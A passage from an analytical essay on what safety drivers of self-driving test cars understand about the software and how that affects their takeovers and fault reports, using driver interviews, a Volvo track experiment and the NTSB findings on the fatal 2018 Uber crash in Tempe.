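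P8 said meeting the company's requirements was part of the job, and most drivers followed their company's policy in calm conditions. They said they took over on instinct in an emergency, whatever the policy was. So even at P23's company, drivers would have learned most from waiting when little was at stake.

A crash in Mountain View, California, shows how hard it can be to judge a takeover from the driver's seat. A Waymo test driver took control after seeing a car on the left move abruptly towards the Waymo vehicle, and the collision that followed injured a motorcyclist. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes it as a manual collision because a person was driving when it happened. The driver had a good reason to take over, but after that nobody in the car could see how the software would have dealt with the other car or the motorcyclist.

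Developers can use simulation to work out part of what the car would have done without the takeover. They feed the sensor recording from before the takeover into the software and let a simulated car continue from there. This works well for a stationary object such as a box. It works less well in traffic, because the other drivers on the recording were reacting to what the real car did, and the simulator has to estimate how they would have reacted to something else. Safety drivers can learn from the result only if someone tells them about it. Chu and colleagues report that drivers had no official method for calibrating their ideas once they were working with the car long-term, so they probably seldom heard the results of such simulations.

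On rare occasions, when the car did something strange and there were no other cars on the road, P24 deliberately didn't intervene, out of curiosity about what it would do next. P24 knew that this was against the rules and that the system might record it. This tested P24's beliefs about the car directly, in fairly safe conditions. But because the road was empty, P24 could learn little about how the car behaves around other road users, such as a cyclist about to swing out or a van close behind.

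## How gaps in understanding affect takeovers and fault reports

P24 could wait to see what the car would do because the road was empty. With an obstacle ahead, waiting uses up the distance needed for braking. Drivers decide how long to wait based on what they expect the car to do, so a wrong belief about the car can make them take over too late or unnecessarily. It can also lead them to report the wrong fault.

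### Waiting for the car to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when the safety driver notices a box 40 m ahead. If he decides at once to brake, takes one second to react and slows the car at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 14 m while he reacts and 16 m while braking, so it stops 10 m short of the box. If he first waits one second for the system to brake by itself, and it doesn't, the car hits the box at about 24 km/h.

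| Time spent waiting for the system | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The car stops 10 m before the box |
| 0.5 seconds | The car stops 3 m before the box |
| 0.8 seconds | The car hits the box at 13 km/h |
| 1 second | The car hits the box at 24 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | The car hits the box at 41 km/h |
| 2 seconds | The car hits the box at 50 km/h, before the driver has braked |

The impact speed rises so steeply because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. The driver who waited one second still had three quarters of the braking distance he needed, but braking over that distance only halved his speed.

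If the car normally brakes gently, as in the earlier box example, the driver has less than two tenths of a second to see whether it has started braking. If he wrongly thinks it always brakes later than that, he won't worry when it hasn't started, and he will wait too long to take over.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues measured how often drivers wait too long to act. They recruited 106 Volvo Cars employees, leaving out anyone who developed automated driving or worked as a test driver. On a closed track, each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, which was a car-shaped balloon or a full rubbish bag.

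The Volvo stopped by itself for the first 30 drivers. Only one of them began to steer before it braked, and another was asleep. The car did not respond to the obstacle for the other 76 drivers, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

All 76 drivers had received instructions. Sixteen had read a two-page manual that told them to supervise the car continuously, and five of them crashed. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, most of them between a day and two weeks before the drive. The trainers told them that the car did not detect objects on the road and explained a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer to avoid one. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed. Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either: nine of the 30 drivers who got them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't get them.

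Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One remembered thinking at first that the car might handle it. On a scale from one to seven, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8. But they gave these ratings after the event, when drivers who had crashed had a reason to say they had trusted the car.

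The phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's title describes some of the drivers better than others. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, against 7% of those who didn't crash, so inattention probably contributed. However, the five who crashed after reading the manual all kept their eyes on the road throughout those five seconds. There was a similar result in the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Drivers first braked or steered significantly later when the car was driving than when they were, but the automation made no consistent difference to when they first looked at the hazard.

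Trained drivers crashed into the kind of object that trainers had told them the car would fail to detect, which is troubling for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by teaching. Victor and colleagues suggest that the trust drivers build up during a smooth drive may override what they learned beforehand. The drivers may also have forgotten the lesson, since Victor and colleagues do not report testing what anyone remembered. The experiment can't show that the training was useless, because every driver who faced an obstacle without automatic braking had received fairly detailed instructions. The trained drivers were also split into groups of 15, so only a very large difference between groups would have been noticeable.

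Information can also come too late to use. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) cites earlier work in which giving drivers a system manual during a takeover did not help them.

### Volvo employees and safety drivers

I would expect fewer than 28% of safety drivers to crash in the situation the Volvo employees faced, but nobody has measured how many fewer. Safety drivers regularly see the car make mistakes, companies hire them for their quick reactions, and they may lose their jobs after an accident. The Volvo employees knew they were in an experiment with two test leaders in the car, one of whom acted as a backup safety driver. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual had decided not to intervene. Some employees said afterwards that it was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, but a safety driver on a public road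 has no reason to think like this.

Seeing one failure does not seem to protect drivers enough. Halfway through the drive, the Volvo drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual. Six of them didn't correct it, and a quarter of an hour later five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. A safety driver sees many more failures than that, but fewer as the software improves. In a mature test car, he may have had weeks of smooth driving before a box appears ahead, and his company may also want him to hold back from taking over.

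None of the drivers Chu and colleagues quote describes a crash caused by waiting for the car to react. P7 comes closest, having nearly hit an obstacle after an engineer told him the car was fixed. P3 said that in some unexpected situations it is too late to take over and nobody could change the outcome. That may be true, as when a child runs out from behind a van. But in some of those situations, a driver who knew more about the car might have moved a foot over the brake a second earlier.

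### Taking over when the car would have coped

The Chinese drivers talked much more about wanting control than about waiting. Of the 26, 21 described a general preference for taking over in risky situations, even if the car might be right. P16 expressed this most strongly, and would still overrule the car in the next disagreement even if it had often been right and P16 wrong in earlier ones. P10 felt relieved and safer when holding the wheel.

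Chu and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people tended to accept an automated system's suggestions. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because one of the two works they cite for it appears from its title to be about pedestrians and cities. According to Chu and colleagues, the drivers trusted their own judgement because they could not find out quickly enough what the car had decided and why.

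Such an attitude does not protect a driver from taking over too late, because it only matters once he thinks the situation is risky. A driver who is sure that the car will stop for the box doesn't think it is risky. He can therefore take over too late at a box that looks easy, even if he also takes over needlessly at junctions that look dangerous.

Whether needless takeovers are the safe mistake, as their defenders usually say, depends on how often the car fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car fails in five out of 100 scenes of a certain kind, that every failure causes a collision unless the driver steps in, and that one hurried takeover in 200 causes a collision of its own. In 1,000 such scenes, a driver who always takes over has five collisions and one who never does has 50, so taking over by default is clearly right. If a later version of the software fails only once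 in 1,000 scenes, the driver who always takes over still has five collisions, while the one who never does has only one.

A safety driver can rarely know which of these cars he is in, because a rare fault may not appear before the next update. The company is testing the car because it may fail, so taking over is probably safer as long as he doesn't know. But P16 would keep overruling the car even after learning that it was usually right, and with the later version that would be more dangerous than leaving the car in control.

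A driver who knew the car better could use different defaults for different scenes, such as leaving the car alone at the busy junction, which it handles well, and taking over early near a box. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Tesla owner who already does something like this. The owner brakes whenever the car doesn't slow for a stop sign as soon as expected, and has never felt unsafe using the system. Whether the braking is necessary depends on how accurate the owner's expectation is.

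### How a needless takeover does harm

Suppose the car has detected the box and is steering around it into an empty lane. The safety driver has only seen it brake for obstacles, so he mistakes the swerve for a fault and presses the brake to slow down. In the cars that most of the Chinese drivers worked with, braking turns off all the automation, including the steering. He is now halfway between two lanes with the wheel turned, and has to finish a manoeuvre he didn't plan while a van approaches from behind. P25 said that some novices sometimes can't take in enough of what is around the car, which makes accidents likely. Novices may therefore be the most likely both to misread the swerve and to brake without having checked the mirror.

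Chu and colleagues cite the engineer Villemeur's claim that someone supervising a system in an unexpected, high-consequence emergency will almost certainly make the wrong decision if there is little time. This can't be true of emergencies in general, because 55 of the 76 Volvo employees avoided the obstacle with about three seconds to act. But avoiding a visible obstacle straight ahead is fairly simple compared with deciding whether the car's own manoeuvre is better than the driver's. The driver's knowledge of the car should matter more in that harder decision.

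Drivers also take over for reasons that have little to do with what they believe about the car. P13 said that a driver who takes over before an accident may be blamed for being involved in it, but a driver who doesn't has failed to do his job. At some companies, the employer accepts full responsibility if the driver didn't interfere with the automation, which gives him a reason not to take over. The drivers said they would take over anyway. P11 would do so even if taking over couldn't prevent the crash, and P16 doubted that the company would keep its word. Two thirds of the drivers thought their company's rules about responsibility were unfair.

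Chu and colleagues mention drivers who took over out of embarrassment, to hide the car's deficiencies from other road users. More technical knowledge would not prevent such takeovers. A driver may know that a car hesitating at a green light will move in a few seconds and still take over because people behind are hooting.

### A report with the wrong cause

After a takeover, engineers search the record for a defect, and the driver may tell them what he thinks went wrong. Suppose he brakes for a box in time. The lidar measured it well, but the perception software labelled it a plastic bag, so the planner ignored it. The driver remembers the company's warning about low objects and, like many of his colleagues, suspects the hardware first, so he reports that a sensor missed the box.

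Whoever sorts the reports sends this one to the engineers responsible for sensors. They open the recording, find plenty of laser measurements from the box, and close the report because the lidar was working. If the driver hears back, he hears that the lidar is fine, and he may assume the problem was a one-off. The people who maintain the labelling software never see the report, so the next driver who encounters a box has the same problem.

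A good engineer who saw that the lidar had detected the box would go on to check how the software had labeled it, find the mistake and pass the case on. The company would then lose only an hour or two to the driver's error. The harm from a wrong report therefore depends on how the company handles it, which Chu and colleagues don't describe. The driver's opinion matters more after an early takeover, because the engineer has less recorded evidence to check it against.

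Some takeovers happen without any fault in the automation. A driver who took over out of embarrassment may not want to report that reason. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla owners describe switching off the automation by accident. One said this happens if the steering wheel jerks while the driver's hands are on it. If a safety driver does the same and doesn't mention it, an engineer may spend time looking for a software fault that doesn't exist.

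Researchers can also present a driver's explanation as a finding. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) quote a Tesla owner who said that bright sunlight had blinded one of the car's cameras. They attribute the cause to the driver when they introduce the quotation, but in their summary they write that the blind-spot monitoring "occasionally failed to function correctly due to sensor interference from direct sunlight", without mentioning that this was the driver's theory. He may well be right, since low sun does dazzle cameras, but nobody checked the car's data, and a reader of the summary alone would think somebody had. A safety driver's guess can come to be treated as fact in the same way when an engineer copies it from a report into a list of known faults.

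### When nobody answers

Drivers could learn that they had blamed the wrong part for a fault if someone told them what the engineers found. One driver, P15, got no such answer after reporting a problem at one intersection several times along with colleagues. The problem still happened whenever the car approached the intersection, and P15 felt that the company didn't want to pay attention.

P15's company may have ignored the reports, or its engineers may have been working on a difficult fault or decided that others were more urgent. The reports may also have been too vague to act on or have named the wrong cause. P15 checks the sensors first when a car stalls, but Chu and colleagues don't say what P15 wrote about the intersection. A fault that returns at one place is more likely to come from the map, or from how the software interprets that junction, than from a dirty lens, which would go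 wherever the car goes. If P15 had reported a sensor fault, an engineer explaining this in one sentence would have corrected the mistake.

All of these possibilities looked the same to P15. Drivers who feel neglected may stop reporting, although the interviews don't show whether anyone did. If they did, the company would receive fewer reports about the intersection and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

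The silence also affects takeovers. P15 knew to expect trouble at one intersection and could take over before it every time, but without knowing the cause, P15 couldn't tell which other intersections to worry about.

### The missing measurement

No known study has compared what safety drivers understand about the technology with how well they take over. Chu and colleagues' warnings about poor knowledge are based on interviews. Victor and colleagues measured crashes among ordinary drivers, not safety drivers, and didn't test their knowledge. The best evidence that people's mental model of a system affects how they react when it fails comes from Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' small study of adaptive cruise control.

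*The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, uses a design that would suit a study of safety drivers. Researchers recruited people with varying experience of adaptive cruise control and trained them so that some had a strong mental model of it and others a weak one. The participants then drove in a simulator and met situations the system did not respond to, including a work zone, a slow motorcycle and a vehicle ahead that was off to one side.

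In this design, the researchers decide which training each driver gets, so they can be more confident that knowledge caused any improvement in takeovers. If a company only compared its safety drivers' quiz scores with their takeovers, the drivers with the best scores might also be the most experienced or the most interested in the job, like P17, who sought out engineers to learn from. Their experience or interest could then explain their better takeovers.

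A simulator study of safety drivers would also have to count needless takeovers. A driver who brakes at every shadow will always brake in time for a box in the road, so he would score very well if the study measured only reaction times. The simulator would therefore have to include scenes that look dangerous but that the car handles well, as well as boxes that the car ignores.

### Who is supposed to understand the car

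Some philosophers and engineers argue that somebody ought to understand an automated system whether or not this improves anyone's reactions. They call for "meaningful human control", which means that people keep enough control over automated systems to remain morally responsible for what the systems do. The idea came from the debate about autonomous weapons.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved. For example, if the driver has a reason to slow down for a cyclist, the car should slow down. The second, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system both understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour.

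Suryana and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, applied both conditions to Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They analysed 99 of 103 existing interviews with owners, leaving out four in German. For tracking, they looked for passages about four safety features, compared the owners' descriptions with Tesla's, and noted whether the owners felt safe and trusted the feature. More than 80% of the passages about blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. They had prevented some accidents, but owners also complained that the car braked for no reason and missed debris. One owner had taken over, believing the car would otherwise drive over a piece of wood at motorway speed.

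For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the responsible person, because Tesla does. They based what the driver should know on Tesla's instructions to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel. They found that owners generally knew these rules but didn't always follow them. Thirty-nine talked about driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 about using one. Several were less alert on Autopilot than on the Beta, and one no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, though the others didn't necessarily disagree.

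An owner could pass this test while believing that the car stops for every box, because the test covers the driver's duties and not the car's abilities. Many instructions to safety drivers have the same gap. P19's leader had a clear rule about prompt takeovers, but a driver could know the rule without knowing what the car is about to get wrong.

The owners' feelings are no better a guide. In their earlier analysis of the same interviews, Suryana and colleagues found seven passages in which owners felt safe even though the car had not braked as they wanted. Some felt safe because they were ready to override it. They were relying on their own ability to notice the problem in time, and a company relies on the same ability in a safety driver when it puts one in a car it doesn't yet trust.

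Safety drivers fit the tracing condition poorly. Chu and colleagues report that Chinese law held the drivers responsible when a test car broke the traffic rules, and P15's company held the safety driver responsible for every accident. Yet the engineers and developers, who were usually not the ones held responsible, understood far more about the software.

A defender of this arrangement could point out that tracing requires only one suitable person, who need not be the driver. It could be a chief engineer who understands the software version and answers for how it behaves on the road. The driver would then be responsible only for supervising carefully, as a driving examiner is. This seems fairer to the driver, but the company would have to give the engineer real responsibility and not blame the driver for every accident by default. The engineer would also have to understand the version. P14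 said the engineers at his company couldn't explain their own update, so there may have been no suitable person in the car or at the company.

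## Training, understanding and attention in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself round an 18 km test loop with only its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained the car's data and a video of Vasquez, so investigators could measure what the software had detected and where she was looking, while Chu and colleagues had only what drivers told them. It is much harder to establish what Vasquez understood about the software.

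### Three weeks of training

Uber chose its operators mainly for their driving. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, applicants had to be at least 21, have one to three years of driving experience, depending on their age, and have no major traffic violations in the previous three years. They also had an interview, a criminal background check and a written test of driving knowledge. They did not need a technical background. Vasquez had driven part-time for Uber and worked as a moderator for internet companies.

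The training took at least three weeks, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash. Trainees usually spent the first three days on company policies, procedures and values, and the next two getting used to the car and driving it manually. In the second week they practised on a closed course, with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and on the road. Instructors taught them to look out for people on crossings and for jaywalkers. Trainees also learned how to operate the automated system and its limitations, and then took a written test and a driving test. In the last week, an experienced operator coached each trainee on public roads and decided whether they were ready.

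Vasquez trained in July 2017 and passed. She had learned that operators must "hover", keeping their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake whenever the car drove itself.

This course was more structured than the training some of the Chinese drivers described, though like theirs it included exams and coaching by a senior driver. Uber's operators also attended a briefing every shift on the latest tests or software upgrades. The operations report doesn't say who gave these briefings or how detailed they were, so they may have been no better than the rough descriptions of new versions that P22 complained about.

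Operators also passed information to the engineers. They filled in driving reports and gave feedback on errors such as an improper manoeuvre. They used a tablet to "tag" odd behaviour by the car, unusual events outside and faulty equipment. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a harmless one. At the end of the shift, operators had a 10 to 15 minute debriefing with a supervisor.

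Neither NTSB report describes an operator talking to an engineer, even about the cause of a tagged fault. Such conversations may have happened, since the Tempe site had engineering staff. But the site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, and everything in the reports suggests that operators dealt with the supervisors.

### What the car did

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

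| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No path; outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Standing still and driving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
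| 1.5 | An unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore never detected that one object had been moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay put.

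The software had no built-in assumption that pedestrians would cross the road away from a crossing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* goes further, reporting that the software couldn't label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing. The NTSB seems to support this in one passage, but elsewhere explains that the software could recognise a pedestrian away from a crossing and, if the label stayed the same, might predict from the person's speed that they would cross. The software kept changing its label for Herzberg and never labelled her a pedestrian.

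At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking very abruptly. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to hold back its emergency response for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

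The car gave no alert when the one-second period began. According to the final report, the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, though IEEE Spectrum, using documents released earlier, reported that the car alerted the driver during that second. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

The delay itself probably made little difference to the speed of the impact, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within these limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h. By then only the operator could have stopped the car, and Uber had planned to rely on the operator for this. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, the system "relies on an attentive operator to intervene".

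The Volvo's own emergency braking, another possible safeguard, worked when a person drove the car but was off when Uber's system drove, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors and varying how Herzberg walked. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

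### Whether the operators knew

The NTSB reports don't show whether Uber's operators knew about these weaknesses. The final report mentions that the second week of training covered the system's limitations, but doesn't list them or say whether instructors told trainees that the software discarded an object's past movements when the label changed, that it wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers, or that it delayed braking for a second without warning. The operations report lists Uber's policies in detail but doesn't describe what trainees learned about how the software worked.

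The NTSB nevertheless ruled out the operator's "knowledge of the automated driving system operation" as a factor in the crash. It reasoned that Vasquez had received training and knew how the system worked, but it did not report testing her knowledge.

The finding is convincing as far as operating the car goes. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took control within three seconds, tagged the event and switched the system back on ten seconds later. She evidently knew how to use it, but this doesn't show what she expected the car to do if someone walked into the road, or why she expected it.

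The practice with jaywalkers doesn't show that operators knew about this limit either, because an instructor can teach an operator to watch for jaywalkers without mentioning that the software wasn't designed to account for them. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the car was driving itself (in another passage, the final report says "occasionally"). If the software labelled most of these people correctly and slowed down for them, an operator could reasonably have concluded that the car could handle jaywalkers, even though it couldn't handle a woman with a bicycle.

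The Volvo's braking system could have misled them in the same way. An operator who knew the car could brake for pedestrians when she was driving might assume it could also do so when a much more expensive computer was driving. After the crash, Uber left the Volvo system on during tests and taught its operators about it. The descriptions of the earlier course don't mention the system.

In its internal review after the crash, Uber recommended more training to improve operators' "overall knowledge of the vehicle and self-driving system". The company apparently thought operators could know more, but the recommendation is weak evidence that ignorance contributed to the crash, because the review also recommended changes to almost everything else.

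### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined, two operators rode in each car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, the co-pilot or "event tagger", followed the car's path on a laptop, noted anything unusual, called out road signs and talked to the base. Uber trained its operators for both roles.

In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It said that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

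The NTSB concluded that having only one operator in the car removed a layer of safety. A second person could have seen Herzberg, and would also have reminded Vasquez of her duties just by being there. Vasquez would probably not have watched a television programme for most of the trip with a colleague beside her. Uber also relied on operators to report each other's violations, which works badly when they work alone.

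The change also gave the remaining operator a legitimate reason to look down, since she now had to use the tablet. Vasquez told investigators that she had been dealing with the tablet just before the crash, but its data show that she last touched it 19 minutes earlier, when she switched the system back on.

Operators probably also lost a chance to learn from each other, although the NTSB doesn't discuss this. Two operators who had just felt the car brake for no obvious reason were likely to talk about it, and the one with the laptop could write down what happened. An operator working alone could still make predictions, but had nobody to hear them or disagree.

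This loss was probably limited, since the partner was another operator and not an engineer. But the tablet probably couldn't replace him as a source of information about the software. According to the NTSB, its screen showed the route and the car's movement during a drive, so Vasquez could not have used it to watch the software change Herzberg's label.

### Where Vasquez was looking

The video shows Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. According to the content providers' records, her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covered the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse.

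The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

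The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The estimate allows for the road, which curved until 3.9 seconds before the impact, so even a careful driver might have missed her at first. Investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights would have lit her path well enough, although she appears on the car's video only about two seconds before the impact.

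The estimate may even be too cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before the impact. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. At 71 km/h and the braking rate measured by the police, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, so braking about 1.1 seconds before the impact would have been just enough.

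The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely because it usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department provided insufficient oversight. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's committee for overseeing self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

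Uber did not monitor its operators closely or consistently enforce its phone policy. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

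### Would better knowledge have made her look up?

Knowing how the software labelled objects would not have helped Vasquez see Herzberg while Vasquez was looking at the console. She also did not need that knowledge to understand why she should watch the road. Uber had told her to hover over the controls and not to use a phone, and a poster near the drivers' lounge repeated the phone ban. A driver who knew nothing about lidar but was looking ahead would have seen a woman in the road and could have braked.

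An attentive operator might still have needed to understand the car, since the Volvo employees watched an obstacle and still drove into it. In the last second and a half before the Tempe crash, the car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn. An attentive operator who believed the car could handle jaywalkers might have thought it was slowing for Herzberg and waited. Vasquez, however, looked up too late for such a mistake to affect the outcome.

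Poor understanding could have mattered earlier by making it seem safe to look away. The NTSB calls the safety driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. By the night of the crash, she had completed the loop 73 times with the car in control. In a statement added to the final report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed to these successful trips to explain why someone would watch television at the wheel.

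Like the 200 uneventful encounters in the earlier example, 73 good trips are poor evidence that a car is safe. A car that had one serious failure in every 25 trips on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 73 without one. The alert earlier that evening may also have made the car seem safer than it was. The car had warned Vasquez when she was needed, and an operator could easily come to expect that it always would. She might have looked down less often if an instructor had told her that in the worst emergencies the car would not warn her until it was too late. The NTSB's reports don't show whether she expected a warning, or whether an instructor had told her this.

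Accurate knowledge can also make people complacent. Uber's cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times. An operator who knew that, and knew that no pedestrian had died, could correctly conclude that any one glance at a phone was very unlikely to kill anybody. But it would be a mistake to credit the car alone with this record, because operators kept some of the trips safe by taking over. The record is therefore weak evidence of what happens when nobody is watching. This may be the most useful thing a company could teach operators about complacency, and it requires no knowledge of the software.

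It is also uncertain how much of Vasquez's behaviour was complacency. Many people look at their phones while driving cars that can't steer themselves. She set out with the phone already in place, so nothing the car did on that trip can have prompted her to bring it, though earlier trips might have. Investigators could have compared her glances in videos from her first weeks with those in later ones. If she had looked down increasingly as the smooth trips added up, complacency would be a good explanation. The NTSB's reports contain no such comparison.

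The human factors writer Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, rejects the term "automation complacency" as folk psychology that puts the fault in the operator's head. He thinks the NTSB was right to emphasise that vigilance inevitably declines after so many routine trips, but finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributing factor.

Green has a point about the order of the causes. The NTSB writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's last safeguard depended on one person doing so for hours at night. But a decline in vigilance usually means that attention wanders from a dull road, whereas streaming a television show is a choice. Uber's other operators had the same dull road, and the 18 violations show that some of them made the same choice, but we don't know how many more violations went undetected.

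Poor understanding therefore explains little of this crash directly. It may have contributed indirectly if Vasquez overestimated the car, but there is almost no evidence of what she believed, while her distraction was timed to a fraction of a second. The case supports putting a second person in the car and watching the videos much more strongly than it supports teaching operators about perception software.

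### Charges and recommendations

The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Vasquez later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, according to the website Visual Expert. The criminal consequences therefore fell on someone who knew less about the software than the people who built it, although her offence had little to do with the software.

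Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). By then it had removed the one-second delay and updated the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for jaywalkers. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

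Uber also went back to putting two people, now called "mission specialists", in each car, and gave them at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they drove on public roads. The training covered distraction, emergency manoeuvres, and what Uber's and Volvo's systems could and couldn't do. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Because Uber made so many changes at once, nobody could tell how much the extra training had contributed.

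The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing and to evaluate those assessments, including how the companies monitor operators' attention. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

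The sixth recommendation was for Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. The company had already begun this work and expected it to take until 2024. The NTSB lists all six recommendations on its web page about the crash but does not say whether anyone has carried them out. The six do not include teaching operators more about how the software works.

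## What safety drivers should be taught, and by whom

The NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash addressed companies' safety plans and operators' attention. California's testing rules and British guidance do expect safety drivers to know the system's limits, but neither sets a test of that knowledge. Neither applied to the Chinese drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed.

### What the rules ask for

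Under the rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a company may test on public roads only with a driver who "knows the limitations of the vehicle's autonomous technology". The company must certify that each driver has completed its training programme, and give the date. It must also certify that the driver has held a licence for three years, has no more than one violation point, has not been at fault in an injury accident, and has had no drink-driving conviction in ten years. The department has no way to look up a driver's knowledge of the technology as it can a licence.

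The training programme must cover the technology in the company's cars, defensive driving, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The company must also match the instruction to the driver's experience and the system's maturity, presumably so that beginners don't start in the least mature prototypes. An "experienced driver" must give the behind-the-wheel lessons on what the system can and can't do. That is someone who has a test driver's permit and a good driving record and is skilled at operating the technology. An engineer without a permit can't give these lessons but may teach in the classroom.

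California doesn't explicitly require companies to retrain safety drivers when the software changes. A company has to name the software version in each test car when it applies for a permit, and it has to send the department a new course outline within ten business days of any material change to the course. But the rule doesn't oblige it to change the course for a new software version. The California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, as it stood in March 2024, already required a training programme, an outline and instruction on the technology.

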